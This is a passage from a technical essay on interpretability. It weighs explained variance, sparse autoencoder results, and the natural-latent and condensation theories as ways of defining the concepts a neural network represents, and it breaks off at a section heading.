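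Another reply to the rotation objection uses statistics beyond variance. If a and b both follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, their joint density depends only on a² + b², so no statistic can distinguish them from u and v. With most other distributions, the two pairs can be distinguished because a and b are independent while u and v are not. Suppose a and b are fair coins with values 1 and −1. When the coins match, u is ±1.41 and v is 0. When they differ, u is 0 and v is ±1.41. So u and v are uncorrelated but far from independent. *Independent component analysis* looks for directions along which the data are as independent as possible, and here it would recover the coins. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), an annotated satire of interpretability methods, points out that the classical form of this analysis needs as many components as dimensions, whereas SAEs use many more.

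It also assumes that the data are a weighted sum of the factors. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello and colleagues (2019) proved that without some such assumption the true factors can't be recovered from unlabelled data. Their argument works for any independent, continuous factors. They convert each factor to the score it would have on a Gaussian scale, rotate the scores, and convert them back. The new factors have the same joint distribution as the old ones, although each new factor depends on all the old ones. A process that first reversed these steps could produce the same data from the new factors, so no amount of data would show which set had produced it. They also trained more than 12,000 models, and the random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method.

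Assuming that features are sparse and combine by addition helps, but it isn't always enough. Barez and colleagues explain that a sparse dictionary is identifiable (the data determine it, apart from the order and scale of its entries) if its directions are close enough to perpendicular. They think the activations of language models probably violate this condition. Some researchers have responded by retraining the language model together with an SAE whose directions must be perpendicular. This makes the dictionary better defined, but partly by changing the language model to fit it.

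### Memorised data

A list of every flower's petal length explains all of the variance in those lengths. The usual way to rule out such a list as a concept is to count the bits needed to state it. Suppose recording a petal length to the nearest millimetre takes about 7 bits. For 1,000 flowers, the list takes about 7,000 bits, the same as recording the lengths directly, so it compresses nothing. A concept that connects several properties, like "blegg", saves more bits than it takes to state once it is applied to enough objects.

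This is a good reply to pure memorisation, but it is less decisive about coarse tables. K-means, for example, amounts to a table with one row per group. When Heimersheim first compared it with SAEs on Pythia-70M, he reported that it explained up to 90 per cent of the variance, and that only SAEs with more than 100 active entries matched it. Readers pointed out that this comparison favoured K-means because he had taken the SAEs' scores from a website that calculated explained variance differently. He had also forgotten to subtract the mean, which mattered less. His corrected comparison gave the figures of 72 to 87 per cent, which put K-means level with basic SAEs only.

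Even the corrected result is a problem for the reply. With 4,096 groups, naming an activation's group takes 12 bits. With an SAE of the same size and 100 active entries, stating which entries are active takes about 670 bits, and giving their amounts takes more. Storing the table's rows takes no more space than storing the SAE's directions. Whether the SAE's extra accuracy is worth hundreds of bits per activation depends on how precisely we want to reconstruct it. If a rough reconstruction is enough, the shorter description puts each activation in a single group and has no separate parts for "blue" and "square".

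A long list is sometimes the right answer. Someone who knows the capitals of 200 countries has to remember most of them individually, because no short rule produces them. Penalising length correctly favours a rule over a list when a rule is available, but it doesn't show that everything worth calling a concept is a rule.

### Rare properties

A yes-or-no property that is true with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p). Suppose a forager records whether each mushroom is deadly, as one in a thousand is, along with 20 other properties that are each true half the time. Deadliness has a variance of 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.001, while the other 20 properties have a total variance of 5. A model that predicts those 20 perfectly but treats every mushroom as safe explains 99.98 per cent of the variance.

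Rescaling every property to have a variance of 1, as factor analysis does, gives the same weight to every rare property, including whether someone picked the mushroom on 29 February. It is better to weight errors by their consequences. If overlooking a deadly mushroom is 100,000 times as bad as getting one of the other properties wrong, the average loss from ignoring the rare property is 0.001 × 100,000 = 100 per mushroom, compared with only 0.5 from guessing at a common property.

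This reply works only if someone supplies the weights. It is clear where a forager's weights come from. With a neural network, a researcher can measure the loss on passages where the concept matters, but she has to know which concept she is looking for to select those passages. Weighting by use is therefore a good way to check for a known concept, but it is poorly suited to discovering new ones.

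A network could make up for a feature's rarity by giving the feature a larger amount. The variance a feature contributes grows with the square of its amount, so a feature active on one token in a thousand contributes as much as one active on half of all tokens if its amount is about 16 times as large. Training would then push an SAE more strongly to represent it. But a network need not represent important features with large amounts, since later layers can multiply a small amount by a large weight.

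### Properties that matter only together

Some staircases have a light with one switch at the top and one at the bottom, and the light is on when exactly one switch is up. X₁ and X₂ are 1 if their switch is up and 0 if it is down, and Y is 1 if the light is on and 0 if it is off. If each switch is independently up half the time, Y has a variance of 0.25.

Suppose we learn that the top switch is up. The light is then on only if the bottom switch is down, which has a probability of one half. If the top switch is down, the probability is also one half. Our best prediction for Y is 0.5 either way, so the top switch explains none of the variance, and neither does the bottom one. Together, however, they explain all of it:

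Y = X₁ + X₂ − 2X₁X₂.

Suppose a light is on when exactly one of two switches is up, and each switch is set by its own fair coin flip. Measuring surprise instead of variance makes no difference here. Each switch alone gives 0 bits of information about the light, and both together give 1 bit. A weighted sum of the switches predicts the light no better than a constant does, as measured by squared error. This is why linear probes had trouble with the colour of discs in Othello-GPT. The model represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, and the disc's colour depends on both that and which player is about to move.

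The best reply is that we should score whole models instead of their parts. A model that includes both switches and the rule for combining them explains all of the variance and takes only a few bits to describe. We can also add the switches one at a time and score each by how much more variance it explains. The top switch then explains none of the variance if we add it first and all of it if we add it second. If we average over the two orders, each switch gets credit for half.

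The definition avoids the simplest form of the objection if we score whole models, but concepts then become harder to find. A researcher who tests candidate features one at a time would discard both switches. If the light depended on whether an odd number of 20 switches were up, she could know the positions of 19 and still have no idea whether it was on.

The score also doesn't show how the parts of the model are related. In the staircase example, any two of the three quantities (the two switches and the light) are independent of each other, and any two determine the third. We can therefore predict the bottom switch from the top switch and the light just as well as we can predict the light from the switches. Someone who understands the staircase also knows that moving a switch changes the light, while removing the bulb moves neither switch. But a model of the same data that treats the light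 and one switch as the causes of the other switch explains exactly as much variance as the correct model, and its description is just as short.

I think this is the most serious of the four objections. Sparsity, a length penalty and better weights can all improve the choice between models, but in this example they give no basis for choosing. To distinguish the causes from the effect, we would have to intervene or use other knowledge. The score also doesn't measure whether a system can use a concept in a new combination or draw an inference from it, such as working out the position of one switch from the other switch and the light.

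### Recovering features that researchers planted

Real activations don't come with a list of their true features, so researchers can't check whether a dictionary has found them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore made artificial activations from known features. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and produced each activation by adding about 20 of them in varying amounts. They then trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, giving each the correct dictionary size and average number of active entries.

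The experiment compared an SAE's directions with the true ones using *cosine similarity*, the dot product of two directions of length 1. It is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. When all the features were equally common, three kinds of SAE explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the features. For one kind, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth kind, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. For each activation, it keeps a fixed number of the largest amounts and sets the rest to zero.

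In a more realistic version, the features ranged from very rare (about one activation in 300,000) to fairly common (one in 16). All four kinds explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while the others recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common.

Much of this is a failure of the SAEs. The true features, in the right amounts, would have explained all of the variance, so an SAE that explains 67 or 71 per cent has found a worse answer, though one that would look respectable in an experiment where nobody knew the true features. TopK's success in the easier version also shows that the data contained enough information to recover the features. The definition still works if it requires the best available model instead of a fairly good one, but researchers working with real activations can seldom tell how far their model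 is from the best.

Rarity is a problem for the definition too. A feature contributes to the variance roughly in proportion to how often it occurs. With the rates in the more realistic version, the most common 9 per cent of the features account for about 59 per cent of all occurrences, and the rarer half account for less than 1 per cent. A dictionary could omit that rarer half and still explain about 99 per cent of the variance, even if training worked perfectly.

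Choosing a dictionary size for real activations raises a related problem. Leask and colleagues took an SAE for GPT-2 with 768 entries and added entries one at a time from an SAE with 1,536. The 657 entries with no close counterpart in the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstructions. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE did noticeably worse wherever that entry was active. So the smaller dictionary had missed some information entirely and grouped other information more coarsely. A larger dictionary would fix this, but it would also have more room for combinations like "blue square". Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size to suit the task.

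### Different seeds, same data

If explained variance and sparsity together determined a network's features, training an SAE twice should give the same dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same Pythia-160M activations, in the same order, changing only the random initialization. Each SAE's dictionary had 32,768 entries. They used an algorithm to pair the entries one to one and maximize average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if its directions for reading activations and its directions for reconstructing them both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

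Only 42 per cent of the entries were shared across seeds, and only 30 per cent for a larger SAE trained on Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the entries in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these were easy to interpret, such as one that was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A researcher who had used a different seed could have missed that entry and had no reason to suspect it existed.

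Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the SAE's objective, which has many local optima, solutions that no small change can improve. The instability is therefore partly a problem with the tool, since a better training method might lead every run to the same solution. On real activations, TopK SAEs agreed less from run to run than SAEs trained with the older, standard penalty, even though TopK had recovered the planted features best. Earlier studies had found that smaller SAEs of the older kind shared over 90 per cent of their entries.

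The experiment counts against the way researchers use the definition in practice, although it doesn't prove that several dictionaries tie for the best possible score. If two dictionaries score about equally well but share under half their entries, a good score isn't enough reason to call one dictionary's entries the network's concepts. The shared entries are better candidates because their presence depends less on chance in a single run. But agreement isn't proof, because all the SAEs are biased toward sparse, frequent features and could be wrong in the same way.

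### Random directions and untrained networks

Korznikov and colleagues also tested how much an SAE's success depends on learning its directions. They trained three kinds of SAE on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. The first had 73,728 random directions that stayed fixed during training. The second had fixed random weights for reading activations instead. The third, which they called "soft-frozen", let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

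| Type of SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy when one entry predicts a label | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 72% | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 79% | 66% | 0.73 |
| Random, fixed directions | 57% | 69% | 0.55 |

These results are for the BatchTopK design, which fixes the average number of active entries across a batch. The labels covered properties such as the language of a text or the sentiment of a review, and guessing would be right half the time. For the editing score, the researchers copied some of the SAE's amounts from one city to another. A good edit might change the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, but leave its answer for the language spoken there as French.

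Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good results on these tests don't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. They are right about the test with labels, where random directions did nearly as well as learned ones. With over 70,000 entries to choose from, some will correlate with almost any label by chance.

The soft-frozen result is weaker evidence than it looks, though. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the soft-frozen SAEs could still learn a great deal. The fully fixed directions are a cleaner comparison, and in that comparison the trained SAE explained much more variance and was better at editing. Explained variance was the most discriminating measure. It was significantly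 higher for the trained SAEs in all 30 comparisons tested, while accuracy on labels was significantly higher in 21.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals, then trained SAEs on the resulting activations. To measure how interpretable the entries were, they had another language model describe each one and use the description to predict which words would activate it. In many cases, especially with larger models, both the reconstructions and these predictions were about as good for random networks as for trained ones. When they gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, the predictions fell to about chance.

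A random network can pass on much of the structure in its input, including which word it has just received. If an activation is a sparse sum of features, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which changes the features' directions but not their amounts. An SAE entry that is active on the word "lion" could therefore explain some of the variance even if the network has learned nothing about lions.

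Heap and colleagues found that SAE entries for random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, even in later layers, while later-layer entries for trained networks responded to a wider range of words. They therefore don't conclude that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga takes the similar scores mainly as evidence that automated descriptions are still poor. He also notes that researchers who use SAEs to trace a network's computations can keep the unexplained part of the activation as a separate term and check whether it affects the result. With that check, an SAE that misses a fifth of the variance can still be useful.

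The random networks are a problem for the definition only if we mistake the SAE, which is the researcher's map, for the network's own. To conclude that a trained network has a concept of lions, a researcher would need evidence of something that training added, such as a feature that responds to all of "lion", "lioness" and "the king of the jungle" and that later layers use to predict what comes next.

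## Concepts as shared latent variables: natural latents and condensation

Explained variance can't distinguish a set of axes from a rotated version of it, so two people could predict the same data equally well with different concepts. Two recent theories treat a concept as a latent variable and describe conditions meant to rule this out. They aim to show that anyone who finds latent variables meeting these conditions will find the same ones, apart from their labels.

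### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probability to every possible observation but explain the observations with different latent variables. Quine made this possibility famous because it seems to imply that no amount of evidence could settle whose concepts are right. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses. If it is, anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can work out hers.

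They assume that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the observations into at least two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is natural over these parts if it meets two conditions. *Mediation* requires the parts to be independent given the latent:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

Once we know Λ, then, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂. *Redundancy* requires each part to determine the latent by itself:

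H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

Here H(Λ | X₁) is the conditional entropy of Λ, the average number of bits of uncertainty about Λ that remain once we know X₁.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container nearly meets both conditions. A thermometer in any corner gives the same reading, and once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about how the molecules move in one corner by observing those in a distant one. Another example is a coin with an unknown chance of landing heads, flipped 2,000 times. Let X₁ be the first thousand flips and X₂ the second thousand. The flips are independent given the coin's bias, and each batch is enough to estimate the bias to within a few percentage points.

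If we treated every flip as a separate part instead of dividing the flips into batches, redundancy would fail badly, because a single flip gives very little information about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend grouping many small observations into a few large ones.

Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. A complete copy of X₁ mediates, since X₁ adds no information once we know the copy, but it isn't redundant, since X₂ doesn't determine it. A constant is redundant, since we know its value without observing either part, but it mediates only if X₁ and X₂ are already independent. A natural latent satisfies both conditions, so it contains everything the parts have in common and nothing that belongs to only one of them.

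### Why two natural latents determine each other

If a latent Λ mediates and a latent Λ′ is redundant, then Λ determines Λ′. To see why, consider the case where Λ′ is either 0 or 1.

1. By redundancy, we can compute Λ′ from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two answers always agree.
2. Suppose we learn the value of Λ and are still unsure about Λ′, giving it a probability p of being 1.
3. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so the answers we compute from them are independent too. They would disagree with probability 2p(1 − p).
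4. But they never disagree, so p must be 0 or 1, and we weren't unsure after all.

If Alice's and Bob's latents are both natural, the argument works in both directions, so each latent determines the other. They contain the same information, like the same temperature given in Celsius and Fahrenheit. If Bob's latent only mediates, it still determines Alice's but may contain extra information.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker condition would give Alice her guarantee. Bob may use any latent that mediates, including X₁ or X₂ itself. Alice's latent has to be a function of his in both cases, so X₁ and X₂ must each determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

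Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one requires a quantity that we can compute with certainty from either part, and the parts must be independent once we know it. Suppose two fair bits agree 90 per cent of the time. The only quantity we can compute with certainty from either bit is a constant, and knowing a constant doesn't make the bits independent, because each is still a good guide to the other. Spearman's general factor has the same problem. Factor analysis assumes that test scores are independent given a person's ability, but no single score reveals that ability exactly. Splitting a long series of tests into two halves would bring us closer to an exact natural latent, as it did with the coin.

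### When the conditions hold only approximately

Exact natural latents are rare outside textbook examples, so the theory depends on its approximate version. The mediation error, ε_med, is the number of bits that X₁ and X₂ still share once we know the latent. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the number of bits of uncertainty about the latent that remain after we see one part. If Λ has the first error and Λ′ has the second, then

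H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell work this out for the coin, treating every bias between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Λ is the bias, which mediates exactly. Λ′ records whether most of the first thousand flips were heads. The second thousand flips nearly always have the same majority, and knowing them leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Λ′. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from coins within about 3 percentage points of fair, which make up around 6 per cent of the total and could produce either majority. The theorem then implies that the bias determines Λ′ to within about 0.12 bits.

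This is a good illustration of the theorem, but the majority isn't a natural latent. A coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 95 per cent of the time have the same majority, so the two batches still share a lot of information once we know the majority. By a rough calculation, they share about 3.9 bits, and the majority accounts for less than one bit. The exact bias accounts for everything the batches share, but no finite number of flips determines it exactly.

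A compromise is to record only which tenth of the scale the bias falls in (0 to 10 per cent, 10 to 20 per cent and so on). A thousand flips would leave about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about this category, and the batches would still share about 1 bit of information once we knew it. The theorem would then allow another latent with errors of the same size to leave up to 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6 of the category's 3.3 bits undetermined. That is the worst case, and two sensible people would probably agree much better. But two latents can both be approximately natural and still differ a good deal. Longer runs of flips help less than one might hope, because they also reveal finer details of the bias, which the batches share too.

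Measuring errors in bits also brings back the difficulty with rare properties. A yes-or-no concept that applies to one passage in 10,000 has an entropy of only about 0.0015 bits. Two latents could match to within 0.01 bits even if one omitted the concept.

### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that all the parts share. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, allows many latents, each relevant to some of the things we want to know. Demski's review of the theory, *Condensation* (2025), contrasts it with compression. A compressed file is as short as possible, but we usually have to unpack all of it before answering any question about its contents. Condensation organises information so that we can answer each question by retrieving as little as possible.

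Demski asks us to picture an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a fixed list. The clerks keep the answers in notebooks, and each notebook has tags naming the questions it helps answer. For each visitor, a clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged with any of that visitor's questions. The score is the total amount of text the clerk fetches, and lower is better. Shelf space and any thinking the clerk does afterwards don't count.

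Let A, B and C be independent fair bits. We need A and B to answer question X, and A and C to answer question Y. We could arrange the notebooks in several ways.

| Notebooks | Bits fetched for X | Bits fetched for Y | Bits fetched for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook containing A, B and C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One notebook for each question (A and B; A and C) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A, B and C in separate notebooks | 2 | 2 | 3 |

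With a single notebook, the clerk fetches C even for visitors who don't need it. With a notebook for each question, the clerk fetches A twice for a visitor who asks both. A separate notebook for each bit avoids both kinds of waste. No arrangement would let the clerk fetch fewer bits, because each answer contains 2 bits and the two together contain 3.

We have a reason to separate A from the rest only because visitors can ask both questions at once. If they could ask only one at a time, a notebook for each question would do just as well.

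Eisenstat states the theory in terms of random variables. The answers to the questions are the *given variables*, or givens, and the contents of the notebooks are the latent variables. The tags become the *contribution relation*, which specifies which latents contribute to which givens. In the example, A contributes to X and Y, B only to X, and C only to Y. The latents that contribute to a given must together determine it, so that every answer can be recovered.

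### The two scores

The *simple score* for a set of questions is the sum of the entropies of all the latents that contribute to at least one of them. This is how much the clerk would have to fetch if every notebook had to make sense by itself.

The *conditioned score* replaces each latent's entropy with its entropy given the latents above it, meaning those that contribute to all the same givens and at least one more. In terms of notebooks, if one notebook has all the tags of another and at least one more, a clerk who fetches the second always fetches the first as well, so the second doesn't need to repeat what is in the first.

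For example, suppose a coin lands heads either 90 per cent or 10 per cent of the time, with equal probability, and the givens are two flips of it. We use one latent for the type of coin, which contributes to both flips, and one for the result of each flip. Each latent has an entropy of 1 bit, so the simple score for both flips is 3 bits. But once we know the type of coin, each flip has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so the conditioned score is 1 + 0.47 + 0.47 = 1.94 bits.

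Neither score can be lower than the joint entropy of the givens in question, which is 1.68 bits for the two flips. A condensation is *perfect* if its conditioned score equals the joint entropy for every set of questions, and *simply perfect* if its simple score does too. Storing A, B and C separately is simply perfect. The coin's latents score 0.26 bits above the minimum because they include the type of coin, which two flips don't fully reveal.

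*Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* shows that the gap between the conditioned score and the joint entropy always splits into two parts. The reconstruction defect is the uncertainty about the retrieved latents that would remain if we knew the answers. The dependence defect measures how much the latents depend on one another beyond what the latents above them explain. In the table, the single notebook has a reconstruction defect of 1 bit when a visitor asks only X, because the answer to X doesn't reveal C. The notebooks for each question have a dependence defect of 1 bit when a visitor asks both questions, because both notebooks contain A and no shared notebook accounts for it.

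### What two good condensations have in common

In any perfect condensation of X and Y, let T be the latent that contributes to both. T must be recoverable from X alone and from Y alone, since otherwise answering one of the questions would involve retrieving information that the answer doesn't require. X and Y must also be independent given T, since otherwise the remaining latents would repeat information. These are the redundancy and mediation conditions, so T is a natural latent over X and Y. As shown earlier, any two such latents determine each other, so everyone who condenses X and Y perfectly will find A, although some may swap the labels 0 and 1.

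The same doesn't hold for B. Let E be 1 if A and B differ and 0 if they are the same. We could put E in the notebook for X instead of B, because someone who knows A and E can work out B. Every retrieval would require reading as much as before, so the theory gives us no reason to prefer B to E. However, the pair (A, B) determines the pair (A, E), and vice versa.

Eisenstat's comparison theorem therefore applies to groups of latents. If two people have perfect condensations of the same givens, then each latent in one, together with all the latents above it, corresponds exactly to the equivalent group in the other. If the condensations are only nearly perfect, the correspondence is approximate, because some information may have leaked into neighbouring latents. The theorem doesn't show that each latent is unique.

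The difference between the two theories is easier to see if we add a third question, Z, which needs C and another fair bit, D. The three questions are not independent, because X and Y share A, and Y and Z share C. But only a constant can be computed from each of the three separately, so no natural latent exists over all of them. Condensation tags A with X and Y, and C with Y and Z, and any combination of questions can still be answered from the minimum number of bits. It can handle hierarchies in the same way. If we observe points that fall into clusters, and the clusters fall into larger groups, the centre of a group contributes to every point in the group, the centre of a cluster to every point in that cluster, and each point's random variation only to that point.

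They also differ in how they treat information relevant to only one variable. B isn't part of the natural latent over X and Y, since Y contains no information about it. In condensation, B is a "bottom" latent, one that contributes to a single given, and we have to keep it to answer X. Natural latents therefore better match the idea that a concept is something many observations have in common. Condensation gives a fuller description, but many of its latents may be what we would ordinarily call noise, such as the results of individual coin flips. Which latents are shared also depends on the list of questions, so B would no longer be a bottom latent if we also needed it to answer another question.

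Condensation also handles rotated axes better. Temperature and wind speed together determine the two rotated quantities, and vice versa, so under a theory that identifies a latent only up to mutual determination, the two pairs are the same latent. But if one question depends only on temperature (will the pond freeze?) and another only on wind speed (will the kite fly?), a clerk who stored the rotated quantities would have to fetch both to answer either question. The choice of axes is therefore no longer arbitrary, but it depends on what people want to know. Someone who only asked about the rotated quantities would have good reason to store those instead.

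### Weaker conditions and looser matches

A perfect condensation requires every latent to be recoverable from any one of the givens it contributes to. This is hard to satisfy, since a single street photograph is rarely enough to identify the city, though a dozen usually are. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) defines an "almost perfect" condensation, in which any sufficiently large group of the relevant givens nearly determines the latent. The definition also limits the number of latents and requires them to be approximately independent in the appropriate way.

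His example uses a bag of dice with unknown biases. Each observation, or "given", is the sum of one roll from each of two dice, and each die is involved in many observations. A single sum gives little information about either die, but many sums together reveal the biases, which are the latents we would hope to find. If the latents in such a condensation also contribute to sufficiently different sets of givens, Eisenstat expects any two condensations to match latent for latent. Without this separation, he expects only that a few latents in one condensation will determine each latent in the other.

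A random walk illustrates the looser kind of match. Someone takes a thousand steps, each randomly to the left or right, and two people summarise her path by recording her position at a few moments. The first records it halfway through, then a quarter and three-quarters of the way through, and so on. The second uses slightly different times. No position in one record corresponds exactly to a position in the other, but if the second record includes steps 480 and 520, we can use it to estimate fairly well where she was at step 500.

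Something similar may be true of human languages, where a word in one language often has no exact counterpart in another but can be conveyed in a few words. If so, looking for one-to-one matches between a network's features and human concepts would miss much of what they share. Eisenstat acknowledges that his examples are artificial and that the theory needs better ones.

According to *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions*, a conditioned score close to the minimum implies the almost-perfect conditions about recovering latents and about their independence. The reverse holds only with a stronger assumption about recovery, so a near-minimal score is the more demanding requirement.

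### Computing the score

A set of informal experiments calculated the score for small examples and then for features of trained networks. In the simplest example, a fair coin chooses the topic "animals" or "tools", and each of three tokens is then one of two words on that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". The data contain four bits, one for the topic and one for the word choice at each position.

The tokens are the givens. Storing each token separately takes 2 bits per token, so a question about two tokens requires 4 bits, although the two tokens together contain only 3. Storing the topic once, with tags for all three tokens, reduces every question to the minimum number of bits. But if the topic's tags name only the second and third tokens, the notebook for the first token must also include the topic, and a question about the first two tokens again requires 4 bits.

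The experimenter then trained a very small transformer on these sequences. A linear probe read the topic from its activations with perfect accuracy, but couldn't show which tokens the topic was about. Measuring which tokens shared information with the feature correctly identified all three. Deleting the feature and checking which predictions get worse would identify only the second and third, because the model has to predict the first token before it has seen anything that reveals the topic. A feature can therefore be about a token without helping the model predict it. Interpretability researchers who describe a concept only as a direction leave out which tokens the concept is about.

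With larger models, the experimenter compared SAEs, principal components and random directions. Each method supplied a few hundred features, which the experimenter turned into yes-or-no variables by choosing a threshold. The score was the number of bits that the best of these variables saved compared with storing each token separately.

| Data | Result |
|---|---|
| Artificial sequences with seven planted yes-or-no concepts, each true 15 per cent of the time | The SAE came 86 per cent of the way to the best possible score, well ahead of the other methods |
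| First eight words of simple children's stories | The SAE did best, then principal components, then random directions, with smaller gaps |
| Five random words followed by a repeat of the first | Principal components did clearly better than the SAE |
| Random passages from the web | No method did noticeably better than storing the tokens separately |

In the repeated-word test, the first and last positions share the identity of one of 50 words, which takes 5.6 bits to specify. The experiment allowed each method four yes-or-no features. Each SAE feature stood for a single word, such as "gym" or "pen", and was active about 2 per cent of the time, so it could carry at most 0.14 bits, and all four together less than 0.6. Each principal component was active for about a fifth of the words, so it could carry up to 0.72 bits, and all four together up to 2.9. The SAE might have done as well with more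 features, but on this theory fifty features about the same positions are fragments of one concept with fifty values.

These results suggest that methods score well when their assumptions fit the data, since SAEs do well when the shared information consists of rare yes-or-no properties. They don't test the theory's main claim. That would require showing that two sets of features with good scores contain the same concepts. The results also depend on many choices, including the threshold and the use of short passages, and the experimenter trusted the ranking of the methods more than the exact scores.

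### Objections to the two theories

Some data have no good condensation. The staircase light from the previous section, which is on when exactly one of two switches is up, is a simple example. The light and the two switches are the three givens. Any two of them are independent, so they have nothing in common to put in a shared notebook. With one notebook for each, a visitor who asks about all three has to read 3 bits, although 2 would be enough because any two answers determine the third. If we store only the positions of the switches, that visitor reads 2 bits, but a visitor who asks only about the light now has to read 2 bits instead of 1. We could equally well store the light and one switch, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either choice. Demski gives this kind of interaction as the reason why perfect condensation is sometimes impossible, even approximately. The most serious objection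 to explained variance therefore applies here too, because we cannot use the theory to tell which quantity is the effect of the others.

Another worry is that the givens already impose a set of concepts. Wentworth and Lorell need Alice and Bob to agree on how to divide the world into parts, and Eisenstat needs a list of variables before he can condense anything. Demski recommends thinking of the givens as questions that interest us, partly because any way of dividing up our observations already conceptualises them. The experiment on web passages took positions in the text as its givens, so it could find only information tied to particular positions. A passage may mention Tuesday anywhere, so a method that compares the third word of every passage with the seventh will probably miss it.

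One can reply that the theories need little initial agreement to show that two models share concepts. If two scientists accept the same instrument readings, and their models meet the theories' conditions, the models will share the abstract quantities that explain the readings, such as temperature. That is a real achievement, but agreement on concepts still depends on agreement about what to explain.

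The account of retrieval is somewhat artificial too. Demski points out that we can treat "What are the capitals of France and Germany?" as one question instead of two. If clerks could choose which notebooks to open instead of following tags, the most efficient method would be to write out a separate answer to every possible request and fetch only that, which requires no shared concepts. Penalizing the use of shelf space would rule this out, because writing A in dozens of notebooks takes more room than writing it in one. Demski suggests that a theory balancing storage against retrieval might produce shared concepts without the artificial tags, but nobody has yet worked it out.

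Condensation also does not include a procedure for finding good latents. It only scores an arrangement that someone has already proposed. With n givens, a latent could contribute to any of 2ⁿ − 1 sets, which is 7 for three givens but over a million for 20. A defender could compare condensation with Claude Shannon's information theory, which established how short a code could be long before engineers had practical codes that came close. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because practical codes can now come very close to Shannon's limit, whereas the minimum in condensation is sometimes unreachable in principle. Condensation also ignores how much computation a task takes, so it would rate an encrypted notebook as highly as a readable one if a clerk could eventually break the code.

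An older objection applies to latent variables in general. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the statistician Brian Everitt, who complained in 1984 that researchers name factors and then treat them as real things. In his view, a latent variable never contains more than the observed variables and the assumptions of the model. By definition, a natural latent adds nothing to the observed variables, because redundancy makes it a function of each observed part. Defenders can say that this function is special because everyone who explains the data in the required way must be able to compute it. That would explain why people can share a concept, but it wouldn't show that the concept corresponds to a cause. For example, the natural latent over two copies of a newspaper is the text they share, whether one was copied from the other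 or both came from a printing press.

### Do trained networks meet the conditions?

Wentworth and Lorell give a reason to expect natural latents in predictive systems. Suppose a system reads X₁, has to predict X₂, and can carry only limited information from one to the other. A natural latent, where one exists, is the smallest variable that carries everything relevant to the prediction, so the system should tend to use it.

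We can apply this to a language model by letting X₁ be the first half of a document and X₂ the second. If the model predicts X₂ as well as possible, the information it carries forward must include everything in X₁ that bears on X₂. That information therefore mediates between the halves, and the theorem implies that it determines any natural latent over them. But the unprocessed text of the first half also mediates, so it determines the same latent. The theorem guarantees that the information about the latent is present, which is what a probe tests for, but not that the model has separated it from everything else. A tight bottleneck would encourage that separation, but attention in a transformer can access the activations for every earlier token that fits in its input, so it isn't obvious where the bottleneck would be.

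Theorems about idealised language models partly fill this gap. As we saw at the start, Liu and colleagues showed that the activations of a perfect next-token predictor would be close to a linear function of the log-probabilities of hidden concepts. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) proves a related result that uses the log-probabilities of each concept separately, rather than those of every combination of concepts. Its main additional assumption is that the passage nearly determines the concepts. This resembles redundancy, but it applies to the whole passage rather than to each part.

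The theorem partly describes the form of the representation, as well as showing that the information is there. But each activation is a mixture of all the concepts, in proportions that the theorem doesn't specify, so a researcher has to find a way to separate them. The theorem also assumes that the text was generated from a set of discrete concepts and that the network predicts ideally, which real networks only approximate.

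Researchers could test condensation more directly by training several SAEs on the same activations with different random seeds, calculating each one's conditioned score, and measuring how well the concepts in one determine those in another. If the theory is useful for trained networks, the SAEs whose scores are closest to the minimum should agree the most. They might match group by group even where, as Paulo and Belrose found, fewer than half of the individual entries have a counterpart.

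## Whether different learners form the same concepts

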